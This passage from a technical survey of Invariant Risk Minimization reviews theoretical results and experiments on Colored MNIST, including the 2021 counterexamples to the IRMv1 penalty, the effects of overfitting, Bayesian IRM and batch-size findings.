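Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, dropped the assumption of linear or Gaussian data. They split the input into two parts, X₁ and X₂, and allow every environment in which X₁ predicts the label in the same way. X₂ may be related to the label in any way at all. They then prove that a solution of the full IRM problem has the lowest possible worst-case risk over all these environments if four conditions hold:

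- Every representation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments.
- The training environments together cover all values of X₁.
- The representation has more dimensions than X₁.
- For cross-entropy, X₁ never determines the label completely. (For squared loss, the distribution of the label must instead vary continuously with X₁.)

The proof has two parts. First, no predictor can beat the best one based on X₁ in the worst case, because X₂ is pure noise in some environment. Second, a representation that depends on X₂ cannot be invariant across all environments, because in some environment a certain value of X₂ always accompanies a certain label, and in another it never does.

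The label noise in Colored MNIST satisfies the last condition, which a noise-free version would violate. The first condition is the most important because it assumes that the training environments are already diverse enough. Toyota and Fukumizu state that nobody yet knows when it holds in their general setting. Taken literally, it fails on Colored MNIST, because a constant representation is invariant across the training environments, which both have equal shares of the two labels, but not in an environment of mostly 7s. This failure is harmless because a constant representation predicts badly, so the condition is stricter than necessary.

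The theorem covers only the exact problem, not IRMv1. IRMv1 reduces the representation to a single number, which also conflicts with the third condition.

### Diversity and learnability in 2026

With unlimited data, any difference between two environments is enough to show that colour is spurious, but with limited data the size of the difference matters. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure this size with a diversity parameter γ, which is roughly the largest difference between environments in the average value of a spurious feature, given the invariant features.

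Their statistical results are for a linear Gaussian model with k invariant and s spurious dimensions. If the spurious features relate to the label identically in every environment, no amount of data identifies the invariant ones. If there are at least s + 1 environments and they vary in every spurious direction, the invariant features are identifiable except in degenerate cases. This matches the threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues. With m environments, the number of examples needed in each is proportional to

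k·s/(m·γ²),

so halving the diversity quadruples the data requirement. Choe and colleagues' experiments had already pointed in this direction, since IRM's accuracy rose with the difference between the two flip rates.

In a synthetic test with 20 features, four of them invariant, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features identified correctly from 20% to 100%. In a separate comparison, using ten times as many examples raised that share from 70% to 100%. Four environments were enough for 16 spurious features, probably because the algorithms selected individual features and could not combine them so that their variation cancelled out.

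Zhou and colleagues also show that no efficient algorithm can always find the invariant features, even when the data identify them, if a certain problem of finding a sparse signal among many variables has no efficient solution. They hide a predictive combination of a few features among many others, then add one spurious feature whose strength differs between environments. Exhaustive search finds the combination from a moderate number of examples, but takes exponential time. An efficient algorithm would contradict the assumption, even with two environments.

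We learn little about shortcuts from this, though. The spurious feature is easy to detect because its covariance with the label changes between environments. The only difficulty is finding the predictive combination, which would be just as hard in a single environment with no shortcut. In Colored MNIST, the invariant feature is easier to find, since ERM readily learns the digits from grayscale images.

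Zhou and colleagues also ran experiments on a version of Colored MNIST, with γ set to the difference between the colour flip rates in training. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any group of images, such as those with one combination of label and colour.

| γ | Training images | ERM, test | IRM, test | Grayscale, test | ERM, worst group | IRM, worst group |
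|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 82.0 | 83.5 | – | 54.0 | 61.0 |
| 0.4 | 500 | 69.0 | 72.0 | 82.0 | – | – |
| 0.4 | 2,000 | 90.0 | 91.0 | 93.0 | – | – |
| 0.8 | 2,000 | 92.0 | 94.5 | – | 76.0 | 84.0 |

These numbers are not comparable with the standard benchmark, where a grayscale model cannot exceed 75%. A grayscale score of 93% means the label noise is at most about 7%, which makes the task much easier. Li (2026) gives the exact reason in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, using a model that closely resembles Colored MNIST. It has one invariant bit and one shortcut bit, each of which agrees with the label with some probability. For logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, Li proves that ERM follows the shortcut whenever the shortcut agrees with the label more often, on average over the training data, than the invariant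 bit does. This causes harm only if the shortcut is less reliable than the invariant bit at test time.

In the standard benchmark, colour is the more reliable cue in training, so ERM relies on it. A learner that picked the better of the two rules on 1,000 training images would choose colour with at least 99% probability. In Zhou and colleagues' version with γ = 0.4, two equally large environments have an average flip rate of at least 0.2, so colour agrees with the label at most 80% of the time, compared with at least 93% for the digit. ERM should therefore rely on the digit, which fits its score of 90%.

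At γ = 0 the environments are identical, so in theory IRM has no information to identify colour as spurious, yet its worst-group accuracy is seven points above ERM's. Some other effect of the penalty must account for that lead, perhaps that it discourages overconfident outputs. Raising γ to 0.8 adds 22 points for ERM and 23 for IRM. At that setting, two equally large environments have an average flip rate between 0.4 and 0.6, so colour barely predicts the label in the pooled data, and ERM benefits from the added diversity about as much as IRM does.

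## The 2021 counterexamples: predictors that pass the penalty and still use colour

On Colored MNIST, two training environments are enough for the full IRM problem to have the right solution, but the IRMv1 penalty is a weaker test. Kamath and colleagues found settings very close to the standard benchmark in which a predictor that uses colour has zero penalty in every possible environment and a lower training loss than the digit predictor.

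### The two-bit model

Kamath and colleagues reduce each image to two bits. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The digit bit X₁ differs from Y with probability α, and the colour bit X₂ differs from Y with probability β. These errors are independent. Only β changes between environments, so the digit is the invariant cue. With α = 0.25 and the usual values of β, this is equivalent to Colored MNIST for a network that recognises every digit correctly.

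The 2021 counterexamples compare the full IRM problem with scalar IRM, which requires only that the IRMv1 penalty be exactly zero in every training environment. The solution to each problem is the predictor with the lowest total training loss among those that meet its constraint, so the solutions can differ only if some predictor meets the scalar constraint but not the full one.

With squared loss, a short calculation shows when this happens. Because the two labels are mirror images, it is enough to consider predictors of the form aX₁ + bX₂. Write k = 1 − 2α for the average product of digit and label; as before, ρ = 1 − 2β is that of colour and label. The penalty in an environment is zero when

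a² + b² − ka − ρb(1 − 2ka) = 0.

If this holds for two different values of ρ, then b(1 − 2ka) must be zero. One way is to set b = 0, which leaves the null predictor (a = 0) and the digit predictor (a = k). The other is to set a = 1/(2k), and the equation then requires

b² = 1/2 − 1/(4k²).

In the standard benchmark, k is 0.5 and b² would have to be −0.5, so only the null and digit predictors pass. Scalar IRM therefore gives the same result as full IRM. The table gives the outputs for an image whose digit indicates +1; the signs reverse for the other digits. Losses include the factor of ½.

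| Predictor (α = 0.25, trained at β = 0.1 and 0.2) | Output if colour agrees with digit | Output if it disagrees | Mean training loss | Loss at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.889 | −0.308 | 0.218 | 0.985 |
| Full IRM and scalar IRM | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The extra solutions appear when k exceeds 0.707, which corresponds to label noise below 14.6%. The 25% label noise in Colored MNIST, which makes ERM rely on colour, therefore also prevents this failure of the IRMv1 penalty.

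### The failure case

Kamath and colleagues lower the label noise to 0.1 and use flip rates of 0.2 and 0.25 in training. This gives k = 0.8, so a = 0.625 and b = ±0.331. The outputs, a ± b, are 0.9557 and 0.2943. Five predictors are worth comparing.

| Predictor (α = 0.1, trained at β = 0.2 and 0.25) | Output if colour agrees with digit | Output if it disagrees | Mean training loss | Summed penalty | Loss at β = 0.9 |
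|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.156 | 0.0000035 | 0.304 |
| Scalar IRM | 0.9557 | 0.2943 | 0.159 | 0 | 0.382 |
| Full IRM | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.180 | 0 | 0.180 |
| Scalar IRM's mirror image (b negative) | 0.2943 | 0.9557 | 0.341 | 0 | 0.118 |
| Null | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Four of these predictors pass the scalar test. Scalar IRM selects the one with the lowest training loss, which uses colour. At test time, its loss is more than twice that of the digit predictor. It also does worse than ERM, which has no invariance constraint.

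Kamath and colleagues give the three test losses as 0.18 for full IRM, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for scalar IRM. The ERM figure depends on the training flip rates. By exact calculation, it is 0.30 for rates of 0.2 and 0.25, and 0.28 for rates of 0.11 and 0.4, the pair that Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022) use in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* to illustrate the same failure. The order of the three losses is the same for both pairs, but if colour were reliable enough in training that the average flip rate fell below about 0.17, ERM would rely on colour so heavily that scalar IRM would have the lower test loss.

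The predictor that uses colour passes the penalty because its errors in confidence cancel out. The next table shows the outputs it should have given in each environment. These are the average labels, with the sign reversed when the digit suggests −1.

| Environment | Share of images whose colour agrees with the digit | Correct output for these (actual: 0.956) | Correct output for the others (actual: 0.294) |
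|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.2 | 74% | 0.946 | 0.385 |
| β = 0.25 | 70% | 0.929 | 0.500 |
| β = 0.9 | 18% | 0 | 0.976 |

The derivative inside the penalty is the average of the output times its error. At β = 0.2, the images with agreeing cues contribute 0.74 × 0.956 × (0.956 − 0.946), or +0.007, and the images with conflicting cues contribute 0.26 × 0.294 × (0.294 − 0.385), or −0.007. The sum is zero, as it is at β = 0.25. The full constraint applies to each output separately, and the predictor violates it because the correct outputs differ between the two environments.

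At β = 0.9 the predictor is badly wrong. It outputs 0.956 for images whose label is as likely to be −1 as +1, and only 0.294 for images whose label almost always matches the digit. The two contributions, +0.164 and −0.164, cancel, so the penalty is still zero.

### Why more environments do not help

When b(1 − 2ka) is zero, ρ drops out of the equation, so the colour-using predictor has zero penalty at every flip rate and adding environments cannot exclude it. This differs from the Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, where two environments are enough when there is one spurious feature.

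Additional environments can still affect the outcome through the training loss. The digit predictor's loss is 0.18 in every environment, while the other predictor's loss rises with β and reaches 0.18 at about 0.288. Kamath and colleagues conclude that scalar IRM fails even with infinitely many training environments, as long as all their flip rates are below 0.28. Because the objective adds the losses, only the average flip rate matters. Adding one environment with a rate of 0.9 to the original two would raise the average to 0.45, and scalar IRM would then select the digit predictor. This would happen because colour would no longer be useful on the pooled data, which would also help ERM.

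No choice of λ helps either. Chen and colleagues point out that the colour-using predictor has the same penalty as the digit predictor and a lower training loss, so its total objective is lower for every λ.

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the problem to the form of the constraint. The full constraint sets the average label for each output equal to a fixed function of that output, which forces it to be the same in every environment. The scalar constraint with squared loss says only that

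E[φY] = E[φ²]

within each environment, where φ is the output. Both sides can change together from one environment to the next. For the colour-using predictor, they both equal 0.698 at β = 0.2, 0.665 at β = 0.25 and 0.235 at β = 0.9. Nothing in the scalar constraint compares one environment with another.

Also penalising the variance of the losses between environments can fix this. The colour-using predictor has a loss of 0.151 in the first training environment and 0.167 in the second, while the digit predictor's loss is 0.18 in both. Chen and colleagues prove that the added penalty restores the solutions of the full IRM problem in the two-bit model, whatever the label noise. The proof relies on the digit predictor's loss being the same in every environment, which need not hold in other problems.

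### What neural networks do

Kamath and colleagues compared networks trained with IRMv1 and ERM on coloured digits, in both the standard setting and the failure case, using 100 random draws of hyperparameters. IRMv1 beat ERM in the standard setting. In the failure case the two methods performed about equally, whereas the two-bit model predicts that IRMv1 should do worse.

The ERM predictor may explain part of this. Its penalty in the failure case is 0.0000035, about 1/2,800 of the colour rule's penalty in the standard benchmark. A penalty that small has little effect unless λ is in the thousands, so many IRMv1 networks would end up close to the ERM predictor.

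The predictors in the failure case also can't be told apart by their accuracy. The ERM, scalar IRM and digit predictors all give a positive output when the digit indicates +1, so they predict the same classes and are 90% accurate at every flip rate. They differ only in their confidence, which affects the loss. The extra scalar solution predicts the same classes as the digit predictor at any label noise below 0.146, because a is always larger than the absolute value of b. Huh and Baidya point out that accuracy is insensitive to such differences and recommend reporting the loss alongside it.

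The paper's experiments used a low-noise version of Colored MNIST in which colour always matched the label in one training environment and usually did in the other. They replaced the very large λ with an augmented Lagrangian method, which enforces a constraint by accumulating past violations. The comparison model, which the paper calls an oracle, is ERM trained on data in which colour and label are uncorrelated.

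| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94% | 80% | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 93% | 91% | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Oracle | 94% | 94% | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Judged by accuracy, IRMv1 nearly solves the task. Its loss almost triples between training and test, though, which a network that ignored colour would not show. This is the pattern that the two-bit model predicts. (Huh and Baidya describe the label noise as 10%, but no model could then reach 94% without using colour. The oracle's accuracy and loss both suggest noise of about 5%, which is also within the range where the penalty fails.)

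On real images, where some digits are badly written, colour can affect accuracy as well. Chen and colleagues trained networks on the original failure case and got test accuracies of 73.3 ± 0.9% for ERM, 76.8 ± 3.2% for IRMv1 and 86.5 ± 0.3% for the oracle. On the standard benchmark, their IRMv1 networks scored 67.3% and the oracle 72.2%. The gap between IRMv1 and the oracle therefore roughly doubled, from 4.9 to 9.7 points, when the label noise fell, even though less noise makes the digits easier to learn. They also found that IRMv1 needed more careful tuning of λ and the warm-up length in the failure case.

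### Predictors that almost pass

IRMv1 with a finite λ allows a nonzero penalty. Yoshida and Slavakis analyse a version that accepts any predictor whose squared gradient is below a threshold in every training environment. They show that a small gradient does not guarantee invariance, so this version can accept a representation built on spurious features.

Shrinking the output is an easy way to get a small gradient. If the colour rule for standard Colored MNIST outputs ±0.01 instead of ±0.7, its summed penalty falls from 0.0098 to 0.0001. The rule still classifies every image by colour, so it gets 90% of test images wrong.

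Huh and Baidya's networks seem to have done something like this. With the usual IRMv1 penalty on standard Colored MNIST, their cross-entropy loss was 0.69 in both training and test, which is ln 2, the loss of a null predictor that gives each class a probability of one half. Yet their average accuracy was 73% in training and 23% at test, similar to ERM, so the tiny outputs still mostly followed colour. Turning the penalty on only later in training did not prevent the collapse.

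### Sampling error

The probabilities so far have been exact, but a real training set gives only estimates of them. Kamath and colleagues show that small sampling errors can leave the null predictor as the only one that satisfies the scalar constraint.

This can happen because the predictor aX₁ + bX₂ has only two adjustable numbers, while each environment adds an equation they must satisfy. Each equation describes an ellipse that passes through a = b = 0 regardless of the data. With exact probabilities, all the ellipses also pass through the digit predictor, but sampling error shifts each one slightly. Two shifted ellipses still cross near the digit predictor, so with two environments there is usually a solution close to it. Three or more ellipses will almost never share any point except zero.

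A finite λ allows some mismatch, but the λ of 91,257 from 2019 allows very little. With three training environments of 25,000 images each and 25% label noise, the best nearby compromise would still have an average summed penalty of about 0.0000075. Multiplied by λ, this is about 0.7, while the digit predictor's total loss is only 0.375 below that of the null predictor. A third environment could therefore make guessing the better solution under IRMv1's objective, even though the theory for linear models requires more environments. Reducing λ as environments are added or as the dataset shrinks could avoid this, but a smaller λ also allows more use of colour.

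The full constraint is even more sensitive. It requires the share of each label within a given digit group to be identical in both training sets, and two random samples will almost never match exactly. Any practical method must therefore allow some difference, and a spurious feature that varies by less than that will pass.

### Invariant predictors that change rank

A predictor can satisfy the full constraint in every environment and still be the wrong choice. Kamath and colleagues found a case with two truly invariant predictors where IRM picks the one with the higher test loss, because it has the lower training loss.

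Invariance fixes the average label for each feature value, but says nothing about how often each value occurs. Suppose one rule is right on 95% of sharp images and 60% of blurred ones, and another is right on 80% of both. If 90% of the training images are sharp, the first rule is right 91.5% of the time. If only 10% of the test images are sharp, its accuracy falls to 63.5%, while the second rule stays at 80%. (Using the first rule on sharp images and the second on blurred ones would beat both, but IRM can select that mixture only if it is invariant too.)

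*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) gives a related example of a predictor that passes three tests of invariance in the training environments: it satisfies IRM's condition, and its outputs and residuals each have the same distribution in every environment. The predictor still does not have the lowest possible worst-case risk.

This problem does not arise in standard Colored MNIST, where the only useful invariant predictor is the one that uses the digit, and it is equally accurate in every environment. The problem is more relevant to photographs, where lighting, distance and blur change how often a cue is visible.

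### When the image reveals its environment

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, argue that a network can exploit the full constraint because it compares environments only at feature values they share. If spurious features reveal which environment an image came from, the network can learn a separate set of feature values for each environment, so the constraint has nothing to compare. This also helps the network predict the label when the environment itself is predictive of it.

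Standard Colored MNIST gives little opportunity for this. In both training environments, half the images are red and half have each label. Even someone who knew both the digit group and the colour could guess the environment correctly only 52.5% of the time.

Guo and colleagues therefore built a variant, Colored MNIST Plus, with three colours and unequal label shares, but kept the 25% label noise. A parameter, here called s, sets how strongly colour depends on the label and the environment. This is the design at s = 0.9.

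| Environment | Images with label 1 | Colours of label 1 (green, blue, red) | Colours of label 0 (green, blue, red) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training | 90% | 90%, 5%, 5% | 5%, 5%, 90% |
| Second training | 10% | 5%, 90%, 5% | 5%, 5%, 90% |
| Test | 50% | 10%, 10%, 80% | 40%, 40%, 20% |

Green images come mostly from the first environment, where most labels are 1. A network could guess the environment from the colour and then predict that environment's usual label. That means predicting 1 for green and 0 for everything else, which is right 88% of the time in training and 35% at test. Predicting the label from the digit is right 75% of the time in both.

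Guo and colleagues' fix adds a second penalty that, like conditional domain adaptation, matches the features of same-label images across environments. This should prevent the network from guessing the environment, because images with label 1 are mostly green in one environment and mostly blue in the other. The most successful version trains a second network to identify the environment from the features and the label, while the first network learns to prevent this. They trained a small convolutional network ten times per method and kept the version with the lowest validation loss in the training environments. The table gives test accuracy.

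| Method | s = 0.8 | s = 0.85 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.2% | 27.8% | 24.6% |
| Matching alone | 30.4% | 29.5% | 25.5% |
| IRM | 58.0% | 50.6% | 49.3% |
| IRM with matching | 70.2% | 63.9% | 49.3% |
| Grayscale oracle | 73.1% | 73.5% | 73.6% |

The fix recovers most of the shortfall at s = 0.8 and none of it at 0.9. As Guo and colleagues gradually changed the training data from the standard benchmark to the new one, IRM's accuracy also fell gradually.

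These results show that IRM does badly on this dataset, but they are weaker evidence for the proposed explanation. A network that guessed the environment at s = 0.9 should score about 35%. Guo and colleagues suggest that real networks do better because they also use some of the digit's shape. But IRM scored 49.3% both with and without matching, which is what a null predictor would get.

Colour also does not completely reveal the environment, so the full constraint can still compare labels for the same colour across environments. At s = 0.9, 99% of green images have the label 1 in the first environment and 10% in the second, so the full constraint would exclude the green rule, but the IRMv1 penalty would not. With squared loss and labels of ±1, a predictor that outputs about 0.87 for green and −0.69 for other colours has zero penalty in both environments. Its average loss is 0.20, compared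 with 0.375 for the digit predictor. The difference between full and scalar IRM is therefore enough to explain a failure here, even though the environments overlap.

The digit is also not invariant in this dataset. Guo and colleagues assign images to environments by label, so among images whose digit corresponds to label 1, 96% have that label in the first environment and 25% in the second. The full constraint would therefore rule out the digit as well as the colour.

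Balancing the labels within each environment makes the digit invariant again, but IRM did no better, because red has the same relation to the label in both training environments. So after balancing, the predictor "red or not red" satisfies the full constraint, and IRM has no basis for rejecting it. This predictor is 92.5% accurate in training but 20% accurate at test time, where red mostly goes with the other label.

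Matching cannot exclude this feature either, since each label has the same share of red images in both environments. This is consistent with the scores of matching alone, which are only 5 to 10 points above 20%. Even the combined method does not rule out colour in principle. In the unbalanced data at s = 0.9, a predictor that outputs about −0.73 for red and 0.93 for other colours satisfies both matching and the squared-loss IRMv1 penalty, and it has a lower loss than the digit predictor. A similar predictor exists at s = 0.8, where the combined method still came within three points of the oracle. Its success there must depend on how the networks trained, because the objective alone would favour colour.

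## Training explanations from 2022: overfitting, batch size and the shape of the penalty

Among weighted sums of digit and colour, only the digit predictor and the null predictor have zero IRMv1 penalty on standard Colored MNIST. The objective therefore has the right solution, but trained networks score about six points below the grayscale oracle. Since 2022, several papers have looked for the cause in how networks learn from a limited number of images.

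### Memorised labels

*Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2022) argues that overfitting disables the penalty. It proves that any network that fits every training example perfectly solves the IRM problem, whatever features it uses. Such a network has zero loss in every environment, and cross-entropy cannot go lower. No other classifier on the same features could do better in any environment, so the network satisfies IRM's constraint, and it also minimises the total loss. IRMv1 fails in the same way because its penalty depends on the derivative of the loss, which is zero at a minimum. Among networks that fit everything, IRM therefore does no more than ERM to favour one that ignores colour.

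Cross-entropy approaches zero only as the logits grow, so the network has to memorise the training labels with large logits. If it gives every training image a logit of 5 in favour of its recorded label, the derivative inside the penalty is −0.033 and its square is 0.0011. With λ = 10,000, the value Lin and colleagues used, the weighted penalty is 11 in each environment. At a logit of 10 it is only 0.002. The digit predictor has a cross-entropy loss of 0.56 in each environment, because it cannot predict which labels were flipped. A network that memorises the labels with large enough logits therefore gets a lower IRMv1 objective than the digit predictor.

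Lin and colleagues trained networks on Colored MNIST by ERM and recorded the IRMv1 penalty without applying it. They also swapped the colour of each test image and counted how many predictions changed. Both figures rose early in training. Later, as the networks memorised the training images, the penalty fell back towards zero, but 70% to 80% of predictions still changed with the colour. The penalty vanished sooner in wider networks and with fewer training images.

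Applying the penalty helped only partly. With 10,000 or 20,000 training images, the penalties of IRMv1 and two related methods fell to zero, but 20% to 40% of predictions still depended on colour. A low penalty on the training images is therefore weak evidence of invariance once a network has started to memorise them.

### Fewer images and wider networks

Lin and colleagues then varied the size of the training set, using the standard network with 390 units per hidden layer. The table gives test accuracy in per cent at a colour flip rate of 0.9, averaged over three runs. Bayesian IRM is their own method.

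| Training images | ERM | IRMv1 | Bayesian IRM | Grayscale oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10.80 | 67.45 | 69.97 | 72.45 |
| 30,000 | 11.08 | 63.46 | 69.06 | 70.19 |
| 20,000 | 13.58 | 58.67 | 67.02 | 69.45 |
| 10,000 | 18.20 | 35.60 | 66.40 | 66.99 |
| 5,000 | 21.04 | 26.19 | 60.01 | 64.15 |

When the number of training images falls from 50,000 to 10,000, the oracle loses about 5 points and IRMv1 loses 32. Digits are somewhat harder to learn from fewer images, but that explains little of IRMv1's decline.

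Lin and colleagues also found that when data were scarce, invariance methods such as IRMv1 and REx were more likely to fail with larger networks. REx is a relative of IRM that penalises differences in loss between environments. With 10,000 images, widening the hidden layers from 64 to 1,024 units lowered its accuracy from 55.2% to 32.4%. The accuracy of Bayesian IRM fell less, from 67.4% to 63.5%.

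Ordinary regularisation reduced memorisation but did not get the network to rely on the digits. With 10,000 images and no weight decay (a penalty on large weights), IRMv1 scored 95.2% in training and 21.8% at test, so it had memorised most of the labels that neither cue could explain. The usual amount of weight decay raised test accuracy to 35.6%. Ten times that amount lowered training accuracy to 65.3% and raised test accuracy to 49.8%, but a further tenfold increase reduced the network to chance accuracy. Stopping training early added about 6 points to test accuracy at the usual weight decay and 1 point at ten times that amount. None of these networks scored above about 51% at test.

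Memorisation probably doesn't explain the shortfall on the full benchmark, though. In the 2019 experiment, with 50,000 images, IRM underfit its training data. Its training accuracy was 70.8%, while a perfect digit reader would score 75% and a network that had memorised many labels would score higher still.

A small dataset can also harm IRMv1 without memorisation. Lin and colleagues also fitted a linear rule with four inputs, similar to the three-variable regression. As the number of training examples fell from 5,000 to 500, IRMv1's mean squared error at test rose from 2.15 to 13.75, while the error of a model without the spurious inputs stayed near 1. Four coefficients cannot memorise 500 noisy examples, so sampling error in the penalty is a more likely cause here, and it may contribute to the failures on images.

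### Bayesian IRM

Bayesian IRM replaces the single final classifier with a probability distribution over classifiers. It estimates one distribution from the pooled data and another from each environment. The penalty measures how much better an environment's own distribution predicts that environment's labels than the pooled one does, in expected log-likelihood. If the features are invariant and the data plentiful, the distributions should coincide and the penalty should vanish.

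Lin and colleagues ran a simple version in which, as in IRMv1, the classifier is a single number w that multiplies the network's output, but w varies randomly around 1. Each environment has its own distribution of w, obtained by moving the mean by one gradient step on that environment's data. To first order, the improvement from this step is the square of the derivative dRᵉ/dw, averaged over the random values of w. If w is always exactly 1, the penalty is therefore approximately that of IRMv1. Consistent with this, the version without randomness scored 57.3% with 20,000 images, close to IRMv1's 58.7%.

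Averaging over w penalises memorisation. With just two values of w, 0.2 and 1.8, a network that has memorised its labels with logits of 10 has derivatives of −1.19 and almost zero, which average −0.60. The digit predictor, whose logits are ±1.10, has derivatives of −0.21 and +0.14, which nearly cancel and average −0.04. The squared penalty is therefore about 260 times larger for the memorising network, whereas at w = 1 both networks would have a penalty of practically zero.

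On the full dataset, Bayesian IRM halved the shortfall from 5.0 to 2.5 points. With 10,000 images it cut the shortfall from 31.4 points to 0.6, and its training accuracy of 66.7% was almost the same as its test accuracy. The method took 1.5 times as long to train as IRMv1 on this benchmark. Much of its success depends on using the same random draws for the pooled and environment-specific distributions so that their noise cancels. Without shared draws, accuracy with 20,000 images fell from 67.0% to 63.9%.

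The spread of w is an extra hyperparameter, and Lin and colleagues do not say which data they used to tune it. Favourable tuning could explain some of the 2.5-point gain on the full dataset. It explains the 31-point gain with 10,000 images less convincingly, given how badly every regularised version of IRMv1 did there.

### When fitting every example rules out invariance

Lin and colleagues show that a perfect fit allows a network to use spurious features. In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove a stronger result for linear classifiers, that in some settings any method that fits all its training examples must rely on spurious features.

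In their model the label y is +1 or −1, and the input is

x = y·μ_c + θ·y·μ_s + noise.

The vector μ_c carries the invariant signal, and the orthogonal vector μ_s carries the spurious one. Only θ changes between environments. It is 1 in the first training environment and can take any value from −1 to 1 at test time. There are more input dimensions than training examples, and the learner is not given either direction.

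Wald and colleagues prove that, with suitable signal strengths and enough dimensions, a classifier trained to separate all the training examples by a positive margin, however small, has a 99% probability of being wrong at least half the time in the worst test environment. The rule based on μ_c alone is invariant and also separates the training data, but nothing in the data distinguishes it from the many other perfect fits.

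In a very high-dimensional space, a learner can find μ_c and μ_s only from the training examples, so any part of the classifier that is not a weighted sum of those examples has almost no effect. Fitting every example by a margin then requires a substantial total weight on the examples from the first environment, which all contain μ_s, so the classifier also depends on μ_s.

The simplest such classifier is the average of y·x. In the simulations, 800 examples had θ = 1 and 100 had θ = 0, so the average contains μ_c plus 0.89 times μ_s. The spurious signal was twice as long as the invariant one, so the average score for the correct label is proportional to 1 + 3.56θ. This is negative at θ = −1, so the classifier is usually wrong there.

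Wald and colleagues trained IRMv1 and four other invariance methods on such data. With few dimensions, these methods did much better than ERM in the worst environment. As the number of dimensions grew, they all fitted the training data perfectly and lost their advantage, and IRMv1's results became almost identical to ERM's. A further proof shows that when the examples are separable, the IRMv1 penalty itself favours large margins, which pushes the method towards a perfect fit.

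The proposed remedy reduces the number of adjustable weights before applying the invariance constraint. It splits each environment's data in half and trains one classifier per environment on the first halves. It then applies the constraint on the second halves to choose how to combine the two classifiers. This second stage fits only two numbers, which are too few to memorise the data. If θ is 1 in one environment and −½ in the other, the classifiers are roughly μ_c + μ_s and μ_c − ½μ_s. Adding the first to twice the second gives 3μ_c, which cancels the spurious signal.

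The theorem does not apply directly to Colored MNIST, which has 50,000 images with 392 input values each. Wald and colleagues expect a similar result for nonlinear classifiers but leave it to future work. The standard network has more weights than there are training images, so it could in principle fit them all, but the 2019 training accuracy shows that it didn't. The theorem is more useful for explaining why IRMv1 turns into ERM when the network is larger or the dataset smaller.

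### Where training starts

A penalty can also fail before memorisation begins. According to *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, such penalties are either too strong to optimise or too weak to have their intended effect.

On Colored MNIST with squared loss, the digit predictor beats the colour predictor only once λ exceeds about 25, but the barrier that keeps an untrained network's outputs near zero appears once λ exceeds 16. Any λ large enough to favour the digit predictor therefore also creates the barrier. The warm-up gets the network past the barrier, but the penalty's effect then depends on whatever the network has learned about digits while learning mainly colour.

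The paper's solution is Bonsai, an algorithm that builds a varied set of features over several rounds before any invariance penalty applies. The digit feature emerged in different rounds on Colored MNIST and on an inverted version of it, so a single round of ordinary training would not reliably find it. Starting from Bonsai's features improved the test accuracy of several invariance methods and made it easier to choose hyperparameters.

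Freezing the features, so that the penalty could affect only how the network used them, raised accuracy further. ERM with frozen features matched the invariance methods, and on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images, the results were well above earlier comparable ones. This suggests that the penalties are better at choosing between existing features than at creating good ones, and may even damage the features if training continues to change them.

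### Smaller batches and 19 test environments

The 2019 code computes each update from all 50,000 images at once, and most later work on Colored MNIST copied this. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* compared this full-batch training with batches of 1,024 images for seven methods. It tested every network at 19 evenly spaced colour flip rates from 0.05 to 0.95 and ran each experiment ten times.

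The next table gives the average accuracy over the 19 environments and the accuracy gap (the best environment's accuracy minus the worst's). Fishr matches gradient variances across environments, and IRM Games trains a separate classifier for each environment and averages their outputs.

| Method | Average, full batch | Gap, full batch | Average, small batches | Gap, small batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
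| IRMv1 | 67.13 ± 0.33 | 3.43 | 68.33 ± 0.31 | 2.04 |
| IRM Games | 65.69 ± 0.42 | 8.75 | 67.73 ± 0.24 | 1.67 |
| Fishr | 67.49 ± 0.39 | 4.37 | 68.69 ± 0.19 | 2.13 |
| Bayesian IRM | 67.93 ± 0.31 | 3.81 | 68.71 ± 0.21 | 1.35 |

The grayscale oracle averaged 73.39% with a gap of 0.32 points, and ERM averaged 49.19% with a gap of 90.72. Small batches improved the average and the gap for all seven methods and reduced the differences between methods, but the best average was still only 68.81%. Bayesian IRM led IRMv1 by 0.8 points with full batches and 0.4 with small ones. Both leads were smaller than in Lin and colleagues' experiments, although those used a single test environment.

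The paper attributes the improvement to the noise in small-batch updates. A full-batch update follows the exact gradient of the training objective, so the network can get stuck in a poor local minimum, which noise can help it escape. Maps of the loss around the trained IRMv1 networks showed a flatter region after small-batch training, which fits this explanation. A technique that seeks flat regions raised full-batch IRMv1 from 67.13% to 67.79%, about half the gain from small batches.

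But the comparison changed more than the batch size. The full-batch runs kept the original hyperparameters, while the small-batch runs used new warm-up and learning rate values chosen by further tuning. The small-batch runs also made about 9,800 updates (200 passes through the data in batches of 1,024), compared with 500 in the full-batch runs. Some of the 1.2-point gain may come from longer training.

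Widening the hidden layers had the opposite effect, and nearly all the methods lost accuracy above 390 units, the width used in 2019. At 800 units or more, Bayesian IRM was among the three methods that held up best. This extends Lin and colleagues' finding about network size to the full dataset.

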